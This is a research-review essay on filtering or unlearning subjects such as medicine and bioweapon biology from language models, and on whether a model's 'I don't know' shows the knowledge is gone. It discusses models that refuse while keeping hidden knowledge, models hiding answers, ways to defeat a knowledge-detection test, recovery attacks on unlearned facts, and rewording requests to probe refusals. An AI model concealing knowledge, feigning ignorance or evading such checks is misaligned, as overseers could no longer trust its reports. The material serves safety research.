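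The guarantee limits errors on Q and abstentions on P. It can't promise few abstentions on Q, because Q may have nothing in common with the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a simple upper limit, though it can be quite loose:

$$\mathrm{rej}_Q\le \mathrm{rej}_P+|P-Q|_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

where rej is the share of inputs rejected. The last term is the statistical distance between P and Q, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 questions come from a removed domain and the other 900 resemble the training data. The distance is then 0.1, so if the system rejects 1% of familiar questions, it will reject at most 11% of the mixture. If all the questions come from the removed domain, the distance is 1, and the system may reject every one of them.

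Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on this. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs α, their method has an expected loss per input of at most

$$\alpha\,|P-Q|_{\mathrm{TV}}+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

Here n is both the number of labelled training examples and the number of unlabelled test inputs. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is. The method chooses which inputs to abstain on to minimise the worst possible loss across all rules that fit the training data.

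With α at 0.2 and a distance of 0.1, the first term is 0.02. If d is 10 and n is 10,000, the second term is about 0.03. More training data from P would shrink the second term but not the first, because text about other subjects can't replace text about the missing subject.

In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) also achieved such guarantees with less computing. Their algorithm groups inputs by the label the classifier gives them. Within each group, it trains further classifiers to distinguish new inputs from training examples, and rejects the new inputs that clearly differ.

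These results depend on strong assumptions. The main proofs cover questions with two possible answers, and they assume that the correct answer to a given input doesn't change between training and use and that the true rule is among the candidates. For a large neural network, d is usually so big that the bound is useless.

Examining incoming inputs is still useful. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten lowercase letters and tested them on a set in which half the letters were capitals. SelectiveNet, an existing method that judges each input by itself, did very well, rejecting almost only capitals. In a second test, an adversary found one misclassified picture of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a tiny change to a single pixel. SelectiveNet failed on these copies. A simple version of Goldwasser and colleagues' approach rejected most of them, because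 it compared the whole batch with the training data and could detect the unusual number of near-identical pictures.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can do something similar, since it receives all the requests. If many users suddenly send near-identical questions that get past the flag, the company can notice the cluster and block it. It can't do this for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. Any protection there has to come from the model itself or from software that the user could remove.

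## Can a language model recognise a subject left out of its training?

A language model trained without medical text might not recognise a question as medical, just as someone who has never heard of botulism can't tell whether it is an illness or a political movement. The model then couldn't single out medical questions to decline, and the developer who filtered the data would lose control over how it responds to them.

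The alternative is to teach the model the dangerous material and then teach it how to respond. Rathi and Radford trace the intuition that this works better to a 2021 essay by J. Wu, which compared filtering with fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Most of the evidence for this intuition comes from research on toxic language, such as insults and threats.

### Models trained on less toxic text

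In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on text from which they had removed different amounts of toxic material. They used a classifier to score each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 and dropped every document above a chosen threshold. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and measured how well it identified toxic text in four test sets.

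The strictest threshold, 0.3, left 61% of C4, a large collection of web pages. A model trained on this remainder scored an average of 52% lower on measures of toxic output than a model trained on all of C4, but it also scored an average of 5.2% lower at identifying toxic text. Most of that second loss came from deliberately difficult examples. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on one such set, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on an easier set.

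Some of the decline may come from having less training text, since the same filter lowered scores on unrelated question-answering tests by 2.7%. But when Longpre and colleagues instead removed the least toxic 8% of the documents, the model identified toxic text 1.4% better than the unfiltered one. Toxic examples therefore seem to help a model recognise toxicity, and fine-tuning on labelled examples didn't fully make up for their absence.

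Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They kept about 20 billion tokens of C4 in every training set and mixed in posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They trained two models with about a billion parameters on each mixture, then tried several ways of making them less toxic.

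One of these was steering, in which Li and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushed the activations away from it as the model generated its replies. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful language, ordinary fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the replies to one set of prompts.

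| Treatment | Trained on clean text | Trained with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering hardly affected how well either model predicted ordinary web text, while strong steering made their predictions worse, especially those of the model trained with 4chan data. When more than 10% of the training text came from 4chan, toxicity after steering began to rise again, although it stayed below that of the steered clean model.

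Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the entanglement of a concept i by its overlap with the closest other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\left|v_i\cdot v_j\right|$$

Each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and they became less entangled as Li and colleagues added examples of them. If a model's direction for toxicity overlaps with its direction for informal speech, pushing the model away from toxicity will also make it more formal.

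By the same reasoning, a model that has read almost nothing about medicine would have no distinct direction for the subject, so a developer would have nothing to attach a refusal to.

### What models without medicine say about it

Rathi and Radford tested this worry on their medical models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To find out how much medicine the filtered models had lost, they compared the computing power needed to train them with what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical papers equally well:

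$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

The largest model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens had a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model could have matched it on medicine with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering out whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

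Rathi and Radford then gave the largest models general chat training, asked them health questions that people often search for, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. The token-filtered models answered correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and their answers were relevant or coherent much less often.

The paper reprints the answers to five randomly chosen questions. One question was how adults usually get botulism, a form of poisoning by a bacterial toxin. The model trained with loss masking, which could read medical words but didn't learn to predict them, answered "bullying, peer pressure, and social media". When asked about treating an arterial thrombus, a type of blood clot, it described the clot as an infection affecting the heart and liver.

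The model trained with document filtering made more fluent and believable errors. It described diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as a rare genetic condition of the pancreas that affects about 1 in 1,000 people. A reader who might doubt the botulism answer at once has little reason to doubt this one.

None of the 15 sample answers from the three filtered models contains an admission of ignorance. Leaving the subject out of training didn't make the models abstain, but they might still have been able to recognise it.

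### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford looked for signs of recognition by training linear probes on the models' internal activations to tell medical tokens from other tokens. The probes did almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered ones. They did somewhat worse on the small token-filtered models, but the gap closed as the models got larger.

A probe shows only that the information is there, so Rathi and Radford also checked whether the models could learn to act on it. They fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer everyday instructions normally. They then tested the models on new examples of both, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

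The model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the loss-masked model refused slightly fewer than the unfiltered one. Neither refused noticeably more ordinary requests than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Learning to refuse medical questions didn't require medical knowledge, and that knowledge may even have made it harder. A model trained on how people get botulism can produce a good answer, which competes with the refusal.

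The failure of document filtering is harder to explain. Rathi and Radford's token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the training documents, but their document filter removed only 18% of them, so at least seven in ten of the remaining documents contained some medical language. The document-filtered model may have learned too little medicine to treat it as a distinct subject, but enough that it didn't stand out as unfamiliar.

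The wording of the refusals may also have been part of the problem. In a second version of the test, Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. The document-filtered model then refused far fewer ordinary requests.

Both versions compared health questions with general instructions. Neither had separate biology questions, so the results don't show how often a model that has learned to refuse medical questions would also refuse to explain how a cell divides.

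### Telling unseen text from seen text

These results seem to conflict with the research on toxicity, but Rathi and Radford argue that the two tasks are different. A model trained on clean text has still seen most of the words used in insults, so to identify an insult it has to distinguish between uses of the same words. A model trained without medicine only has to detect that it was rarely or never trained to predict medical words, which is much easier.

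Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. The probes did substantially worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered or document-filtered ones, even though all the models could separate either field from non-medical text about equally well. Similarly, a person who knows no Finnish can tell Finnish from English but can't tell whether a Finnish page is about neurology or infectious disease.

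This limits what a developer can ask of such a model. It may learn to reply "I can't answer medical questions", but it would struggle to follow one policy for infectious disease and another for neurology, such as refusing all questions about viruses but telling anyone who describes the signs of a stroke to call an ambulance. Rathi and Radford ran this comparison only on their smallest models, with 61 million parameters, so larger ones might do better.

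A separate classifier could make the finer distinctions, because it can learn from medical text that the main model never sees. Rathi and Radford filtered their training data with a classifier of 224 million parameters, about an eighth the size of their largest model. A company could adapt such a classifier to flag requests to models on its own servers.

Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous subjects, and they caution that their findings may not extend to dangerous capabilities, other domains or larger models. The same caution applies to the refusal test. Other researchers have filtered biothreat material out of the training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but a developer who wants a model to decline biothreat questions would need to repeat the test on that subject.

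### How fine-tuning sets the default reply

Fine-tuning affects how a filtered model answers medical questions, even if nobody trains it to refuse them. The image classifiers in the previous section drifted towards the best constant guess for their training data as inputs became less familiar. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found a similar drift in language models, but towards the replies given to unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data.

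That part consists of the unfamiliar examples, whose questions require facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining. With a familiar example, fine-tuning can build on a link between question and answer that the model already has. With an unfamiliar one there is no link to build on, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to learn what answers to such questions generally look like. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

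$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

D_unf is the set of unfamiliar examples, x_i is a question and s_i is the target reply or the reward for possible replies. P is a single set of probabilities over replies that the model would use for every question in D_unf.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, they trained the model on four-option questions and made B or C the right answer to every unfamiliar one. On new questions that the model knew little about, its predictions approached 50% B and 50% C. When they instead spread the right answers evenly over the four letters, its predictions also became even.

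A second experiment used trivia questions without options. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the model on the same questions with different labels:

- The first copy trained on the right answer to every question. It gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- The second trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and the right answer for the rest. It said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar.
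- The third trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but Kang and colleagues didn't match them to the unfamiliar questions. It abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The third copy shows that adding refusals to a model's training data teaches it when to abstain only if the developer pairs them with questions the model can't answer.

Reinforcement learning gave the same pattern. Kang and colleagues rewarded a correct answer with 2 points and took away 3 for a wrong one. On a four-option question, a random guess then scores

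$$0.25\times 2+0.75\times(-3)=-1.75$$

on average. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing was the better choice, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained.

For a model trained without medicine, nearly every medical question is unfamiliar. If its chat training includes confident answers to health questions, it can learn the style of those answers without learning the facts. This may be why a model asked to explain botulism writes fluently about bullying instead. Replacing those answers with "I don't know" should give the model a safer default.

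Reward models, which developers often use to score a language model's replies during reinforcement learning, can also be wrong about a missing subject. Kang and colleagues found that reward models, too, fall back on what they learned from unfamiliar examples in training. If those examples were all correct answers, the reward model tends to rate unfamiliar answers as correct whether or not they are. A reward model built from the same filtered text might therefore give high scores to invented medical advice. In their experiments, scores that were too high did more harm than scores that were too low, so a developer who removes a subject should make sure the reward model doesn't reward confident answers about it.

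Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same sources as their training questions. A model that learns to say "I don't know" to hard trivia might not say it when someone describes a symptom.

The default also doesn't distinguish a removed subject from an obscure one. A model might answer "I don't know" whether it is asked how to treat a blood clot or who won a village chess tournament. To say "My developers left medicine out of my training", it would need to recognise medicine in particular. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a model could learn to do this, but the refusal test compared health questions with everyday instructions, not with other questions that the models couldn't answer.

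### Familiar names with missing facts

Some models also contain more specific signals of ignorance. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for them in Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones:

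$$s^{\text{unknown}}=f^{\text{unknown}}-f^{\text{known}}$$

Each f is the share of names in that group that activate the feature. A feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. Reversing the terms gives a second score, used to find features that are active more often on known names.

Ferrando and colleagues found features of both kinds that worked across all four categories. For example, one is active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine". They also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, a natural version of a removed domain. The features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and the features for known names less often.

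These features affect what the model says. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the main unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma model, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could even refuse a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model's weights to stop it using this feature, it refused far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature could make it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

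The features were present in the version of the model without chat training, yet they controlled refusals in the chat version. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected refusals to an existing signal. This is encouraging for data filtering, because a filtered model could develop the same kind of signal from the names it does know.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Features that promote a reply such as "I can't answer" appear to be active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name and answers "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologises and says it has no definite record of such a person.

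The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues found that several known-name features were weakly active. When they suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

This explanation is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by large amounts to affect the replies, and activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. They also studied selected examples, so the mechanism may not account for most of the answers the model makes up.

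If it does apply widely, different ways of removing a domain should produce different results. Document filtering can leave a drug's name in business news while removing the articles that describe its side effects. The model would then recognise Vioxx without knowing why its maker withdrew it, and might invent a reason. Loss masking also leaves the name visible to the model, while placeholders hide it if the filter catches it. In Rathi and Radford's refusal test, placeholders worked best and document filtering worst, which fits this prediction, although the test didn't examine these features.

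Everyday words create a problem that even a perfect filter can't remove. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with placeholders replied that a cold involves "a lack of heat, usually below 10°C". The word "cold" had appeared in its training texts about the weather. A developer who wants such a model to abstain on medical questions should include plenty of everyday questions about colds, dry lips and sore backs in the refusal training, because their familiar words may make a confident answer more likely.

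## Does "I don't know" mean that the knowledge is gone?

If a model trained without any medical text replies "I don't know" to a question about blood clots, the reply is true, but an unlearned model can give the same reply and still contain the answer. Neither a user who sees the reply nor a developer who only counts refusals can tell whether the knowledge is gone.

Gu and colleagues compared refusals with other signs of knowledge. They worked with two chatbots, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, and with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tested nine unlearning methods on Zephyr and five of them on Llama:

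- IDK+AP is refusal training with the extra loss term that Yuan and colleagues added to protect retained answers.
- RMU, BLUR and ME+GD scramble what the model computes. BLUR is a version of RMU that reduces conflicts between forgetting and retaining, and ME+GD spreads the model's probability evenly over the next token.
- Gradient ascent, NPO and three variants of them push down the probability of the old answers.

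### Four measurements

Gu and colleagues first measured accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, where blind guessing scores 25%. They then gave each model about 1,200 of the questions without the answer options and counted refusals by searching the replies for set phrases. When they checked this method against GPT-4.1-mini on 4,000 replies, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that weren't refusals.

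Next they followed each refusal with the question whether the model was really sure it didn't know, to be answered "Yes" or "No". A "Yes" or a fresh refusal counts as standing firm. The refusal rate after two rounds is

$$\text{RR2R}=\text{RR}\times\frac{\text{questions refused in both rounds}}{\text{questions refused in the first round}}$$

where RR is the refusal rate in the first round. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and stands by half of those refusals, its RR2R is 30%.

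The last measurement adds a fifth option, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions. A model might pick that option because of its position, so Gu and colleagues also replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". A model that picked "I don't know" because of its meaning should stop choosing the option after this change.

The table gives the results for Zephyr. ReVa is Gu and colleagues' own method.

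| Model | Refuses | Refuses in both rounds | Picks the "I don't know" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 3.30% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 8.79% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 5.69% |
| ME+GD | 3.58% | 3.10% | 9.21% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41% | 26.17% | 19.26% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 7.18% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 9.20% |

### Refusals without ignorance, and ignorance without refusals

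IDK+AP produced refusals but left the knowledge in place. After IDK+AP, Llama refused 15.01% of the open questions, but its multiple-choice accuracy was 70.70%, almost the same as the original model's 71.09%. It kept refusing after the follow-up question in only about a third of those cases. Zephyr refused more often, and its accuracy also remained high.

Gu and colleagues call these refusals "shallow and deceptive". "Deceptive" seems too strong for some of them. The training replies included "I'm not able to discuss topics related to biological warfare or bioterrorism", which states a policy and can be true even if the model knows the subject well.

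RMU had the opposite problem. It removed the target knowledge effectively, but the resulting model refused even less often than the original, and reminding it to refuse when unsure helped little. A developer who took a missing refusal as a sign of knowledge would have concluded that RMU had failed. Refusal training after RMU raised the refusal rate to 63.41%, but the model abandoned about three in five of those refusals when the user asked again.

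The gradient-ascent methods looked the most honest on the multiple-choice test until Gu and colleagues replaced "I don't know" with a sentence about California. After NPO, Llama picked "I don't know" for 71.01% of the questions and the California sentence for 71.12%. When they shuffled the options, these rates dropped to 19.24% and 17.65%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The model had learned to avoid the first four letters. NPO also reduced Zephyr's correct answers on a general-knowledge test from 1,591 to 53.

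With shuffled options, the original model chose "I don't know" 9.87% of the time and the weather option 3.69% of the time. This six-point gap is wider than that of any unlearned model in the comparison. Unlearning therefore seems to have weakened the model's already slight ability to choose "I don't know" for its meaning.

### Steering forgotten text towards a refusal

ReVa keeps the form of RMU's loss but replaces the random direction with the state the model is in when it is about to admit ignorance:

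$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVa}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\left\|M^{(l)}(t;x)-c\,\mathbf{r}\right\|^2\right]$$

Here, x is a text from the forget set and L(x) is its length in tokens. M is the model's activation at layer l for token t, r is the refusal state, and c sets its strength. The loss reaches zero when every token of a forgotten text produces the activation c·r. A second loss on Wikipedia text protects the model's other abilities. Gu and colleagues got the best results at layer 18 of 32. Training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

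The refusal state comes from the unanswerable questions described earlier, such as the one about John Smith's neurons. Gu and colleagues asked these questions under a system prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" when a question went beyond its knowledge. The state may reflect compliance with that instruction as well as an internal signal that the model lacks the answer.

ReVa's refusals are still better evidence of ignorance than IDK+AP's. RMU followed by ReVa lowered Zephyr's multiple-choice accuracy from 64.70% to 30.56%. When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa at the same layer without RMU, accuracy was 64.73% and the model refused only 2.43% of the questions. So ReVa produced refusals when the knowledge was already gone and hardly any when it remained. Gu and colleagues read this as a reason to run RMU first, but it also makes the refusals easier to trust.

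Standing by a refusal is comparatively weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. One version of ReVa without RMU stood by 98% of its few refusals, yet still scored 64.41% on the multiple-choice questions. BLUR with ReVa also stood by 98%, and a model that habitually answers "Yes" would do the same. In a harder test that used reworded follow-up questions over five rounds, ReVa's refusal rate fell from 63.98% in the first round to 25.49% in the fifth, so a persistent user would eventually get something other than a refusal to most questions.

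The method also did poorly on multiple-choice questions. The model picked "I don't know" for 7.18% of them (3.18% in another of the paper's tables), a lower rate than with RMU alone. It refuses about six in ten open questions but nearly always picks an answer when the user lists the options. The refusal state came from open questions, which may be why it didn't carry over to multiple choice.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, had already used a similar idea. They compute the average activation for a set of reference prompts that the model declines, subtract the average for the forget set, and train one layer to add the difference to the activations for forgotten questions:

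$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{UV}}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{ref}}}\mathbf{a}(x)-\frac{1}{|D_F|}\sum_{x\in D_F}\mathbf{a}(x)$$

The reference prompts, D_ref, are either harmful requests or questions about invented things, such as imaginary countries. Harmful requests could lead the model to give the wrong reason for not answering, such as that a contract's date is dangerous information. Shen and colleagues therefore choose the layer where replies most resemble "I don't have access to this information" and least resemble a warning about harm.

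ReVa pulls every forgotten token towards one point, but LUNAR shifts each activation by the same amount, which leaves the differences between questions intact. LUNAR's refusals fit the question. When asked for the date of a contract between two fictional companies, a LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the effective date and named both companies. A model fine-tuned without the contract made up a date.

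LUNAR's main results don't show whether the knowledge is gone. Shen and colleagues measured how many words a reply shares with the correct answer and how closely it resembles a good refusal. A model that knows the answer but declines to give it would do well on both measures. The researchers also tried to undo the method, for example by skipping the altered layers, and recovered little. But they judged these attacks by shared words too, and didn't report whether the model could pick the right answer from a list.

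### Teaching forgetting and refusal separately

Chen and colleagues, who proposed "honest ignorance", train a model to forget and to refuse at the same time, with separate losses. They tested their method, FASD, on invented people, each with a photograph and a biography.

The knowledge channel lowers the probability of only the words that give the answer. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", those words are "Jasper Norwood". The channel applies NPO's loss to each answer token, so its effect also weakens as the answer becomes unlikely.

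The behaviour channel trains the model to refuse. This model, called the student, writes eight replies to a question about a forgotten person. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model. Its prompt states that it has no information about the person and should reply only that it doesn't know. At each word of the student's replies, training moves the student's next-word probabilities towards the teacher's.

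The teacher still knows the name, however. If the student has written "Jasper", the teacher will tend to continue with "Norwood" despite its instructions, and the student would relearn what the knowledge channel is removing. Chen and colleagues therefore set the probability of the forbidden words to zero and rescale the rest:

$$\tilde p(v)=\frac{p(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v\notin B]}{\sum_{u\notin B}p(u)}$$

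The mask always bans the first token of the name. It bans a later token only when the student has just generated the preceding part of the name, so ordinary word fragments aren't banned everywhere. If the teacher gives "Norwood" a probability of 0.8 and "is" 0.1, the mask removes "Norwood" and rescales the remaining probabilities, which raises "is" to 0.5. A third loss uses a teacher that is given the right answers to protect what the model knows about other people.

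The table gives multiple-choice accuracy before and after FASD is used to make a model forget 5% of the people. The altered questions are reworded and come with modified photographs of the same people.

| Model | Forgotten people | Altered questions | Retained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.17% → 1.67% | 49.17% → 7.50% | 42.20% → 43.97% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.67% → 5.00% | 60.83% → 40.00% | 59.79% → 62.33% |
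| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.67% → 19.17% | 41.67% → 35.83% | 46.34% → 42.16% |

GPT-4o-mini rated the refusals from 0 to 5 for how well they acknowledged that the information was unavailable. The scores were 5.00, 4.42 and 5.00.

Two controls on the 8B model show that a model can refuse to answer without having lost the relevant knowledge. Chen and colleagues told the original model to answer every question with "I don't know", and it did so every time. When they required it to choose a letter, it was right 43.33% of the time. When they instead steered its activations towards refusal, it refused 92.50% of the time, but still chose the right letter 45.83% of the time when required to pick one.

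Leaving out parts of FASD had similar effects. Without the knowledge channel, the model still refused well, but its accuracy when it had to choose an answer was 50.00%, compared with 64.17% for the original model. Accuracy was 58.33% without the behaviour channel, 21.67% without the mask, and 15.83% with the full method. The knowledge channel alone therefore removed little knowledge, and the two channels seem to depend on each other more than the idea of separate lessons suggests.

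### Worse than guessing

An accuracy of 1.67% on four-option questions is suspicious, since random guessing would score about 25%. The model may have learned to rank the right answer last, which Chen and colleagues call anti-knowledge.

The 1.67% comes from the ordinary test, in which the 4B model could refuse and a refusal counted as wrong, so it may have declined nearly every question. If it had instead chosen a letter every time, a person could rule out that letter and guess correctly among the other three about 33% of the time, which would be a modest leak. If the model always ranked the right answer last, the leak would be complete, but the accuracy figure could be the same in both cases.

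Chen and colleagues checked how the 8B model ranked the four answer options on 120 questions, allowing no refusals. The right answer came first in 15.83% of cases, second and third in 30.00% each, and last in 24.17%. Picking the model's last choice would work no better than guessing. Always picking its second choice, or always its third, would do best at 30.00%, but that could easily be luck. When they moved each answer through all four positions, the model's average accuracy was 27.71%.

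By these measures, the 8B model meets the criterion on the questions it was trained to forget. With only 120 questions, chance could move a result by about eight percentage points, so a small leak could go undetected. Chen and colleagues report the ranking test for this model only, so the 4B model's 1.67% remains unexplained.

A more serious problem is that the 8B model still got 40.00% of the altered questions right, well above guessing. Its accuracy was only 3.89% when the questions were reworded but the photographs stayed the same, so the modified photographs are the more likely cause of the higher accuracy. The model may say it doesn't know a person in one picture and answer correctly about the same person in another.

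### How ordinary models use "I don't know"

Refusals are an unreliable guide to what a model knows, even when nothing has been removed from it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones that nobody should answer outright. One such question is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others contain a false premise, depend on opinion, or concern events after the model's training.

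Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made two models abstain 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science. These models often voiced doubt in their reasoning and then gave a firm answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. The models in both studies are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

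*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that after ordinary fine-tuning, too, models still recognise the limits of their knowledge but lose the ability to express this faithfully. Restoring certain neurons to their earlier state recovered about a third of the lost honesty. So a model that answers confidently may have a signal of ignorance that it doesn't use, and the failure of models trained with RMU to acknowledge their gaps might suggest the same.

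Most of these benchmarks concern faults in the question, whereas a question from a removed domain is usually sound. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tests whether models can tell a flawed question from a gap in their own knowledge. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that the signal for a probably wrong answer differs from the signal for an unanswerable question. ReVa and one version of LUNAR take their refusals from questions that nobody could answer, so they may wrongly attach the signal for an unanswerable question to a textbook fact.

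A model's confidence could serve as a flag instead. In *Calibration vs Decision Making*, Shukla and Modi (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TOFU. The gap stayed at around 0.04 after unlearning, even though accuracy on the forgotten material fell. This is more hopeful than Gu and colleagues' finding that gradient ascent and NPO make models wildly overconfident on biology. But a small average can hide a large error. If the gap is 0.65 on 5% of the questions and 0.01 on the rest, the average is still only about 0.04. Developers should therefore check calibration on the forget set separately. Shukla and Modi also found that unlearned models relied more on superficial cues in the questions, despite their seemingly good calibration.

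### When a flag is evidence

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the model would have refused anyway. Bayes' rule puts this as

$$\frac{P(\text{gone}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{gone})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{kept})}\times\frac{P(\text{gone})}{P(\text{kept})}$$

where "gone" and "kept" refer to the knowledge. The model that Chen and colleagues told to refuse everything has a ratio of 1 in the middle term, so its refusals are no evidence at all. For ReVa at layer 18, the refusal rates with and without RMU give 60.86/2.43, or about 25. This is a rough figure from two versions of one model, but it means that a refusal should greatly raise a developer's confidence that the removal worked.

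*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) shows how low the ratio can be. It tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the right answer either present or missing. When the answer was present, the models abstained on 0% to 63% of the questions. Removing it raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. A model that went from 40% to 45% would have a ratio of about 1.1, and its "I don't know" would mostly reflect a habit of abstaining whether or not the right answer is there.

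Developers can also look for the knowledge inside the model. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a police technique that presents a suspect with the true detail of a crime among false ones. The test takes a set K of questions that the model is known to answer correctly and calculates

$$w=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\left(x_{q,\text{right}}-\bar x_{q,\text{wrong}}\right)$$

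Each x is the activation at the end of an answer option, and the bar marks the average over the wrong options. On a new question, the option whose activation lies furthest along w is the one the model recognises as correct.

When eight models hid their answers as instructed, the test identified the right option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models didn't know. After RMU or NPO, recognition of the removed material fell to the level for questions the models didn't know. This supports Gu and colleagues' view that RMU removes knowledge that refusal training only hides. A developer could defeat the test by training a model to hide its recognition, so the test is more useful to a company checking its own work than to an outsider checking a company with a reason to deceive them.

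Even a model that passes may retain some of the knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that attacks could recover supposedly unlearned facts, often more easily through questions that need several steps of reasoning. For example, a model that fails to name someone's birthplace might still name the river that runs through it. Dingeto accepts that a little more training can bring back some of what the unlearning methods RMU and NPO remove, but counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it.

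A sensible standard for what a model tells its users is that "I don't know" is true if the model can't produce or recognise the answer however they ask, including with a different photograph or a list of options. By that standard, it can be true even if someone with the model's weights could restore the knowledge in an afternoon.

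## Which response gives less help to someone seeking to misuse the model?

A refusal can help someone who wants to build a weapon. They learn from it that their request was too close to the restricted subject, and can reword it and try again. Anthropic has similarly argued that people can probe safeguards they can see.

Unlike a refusal, a false answer gives no sign that the correct information is missing. Someone who believes it may spend weeks on something that can't work, and someone who doubts it has to check every step. Research on Chinese models trained to censor political subjects suggests that false answers are harder to see through than refusals. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that no technique tested removed the false answers completely.

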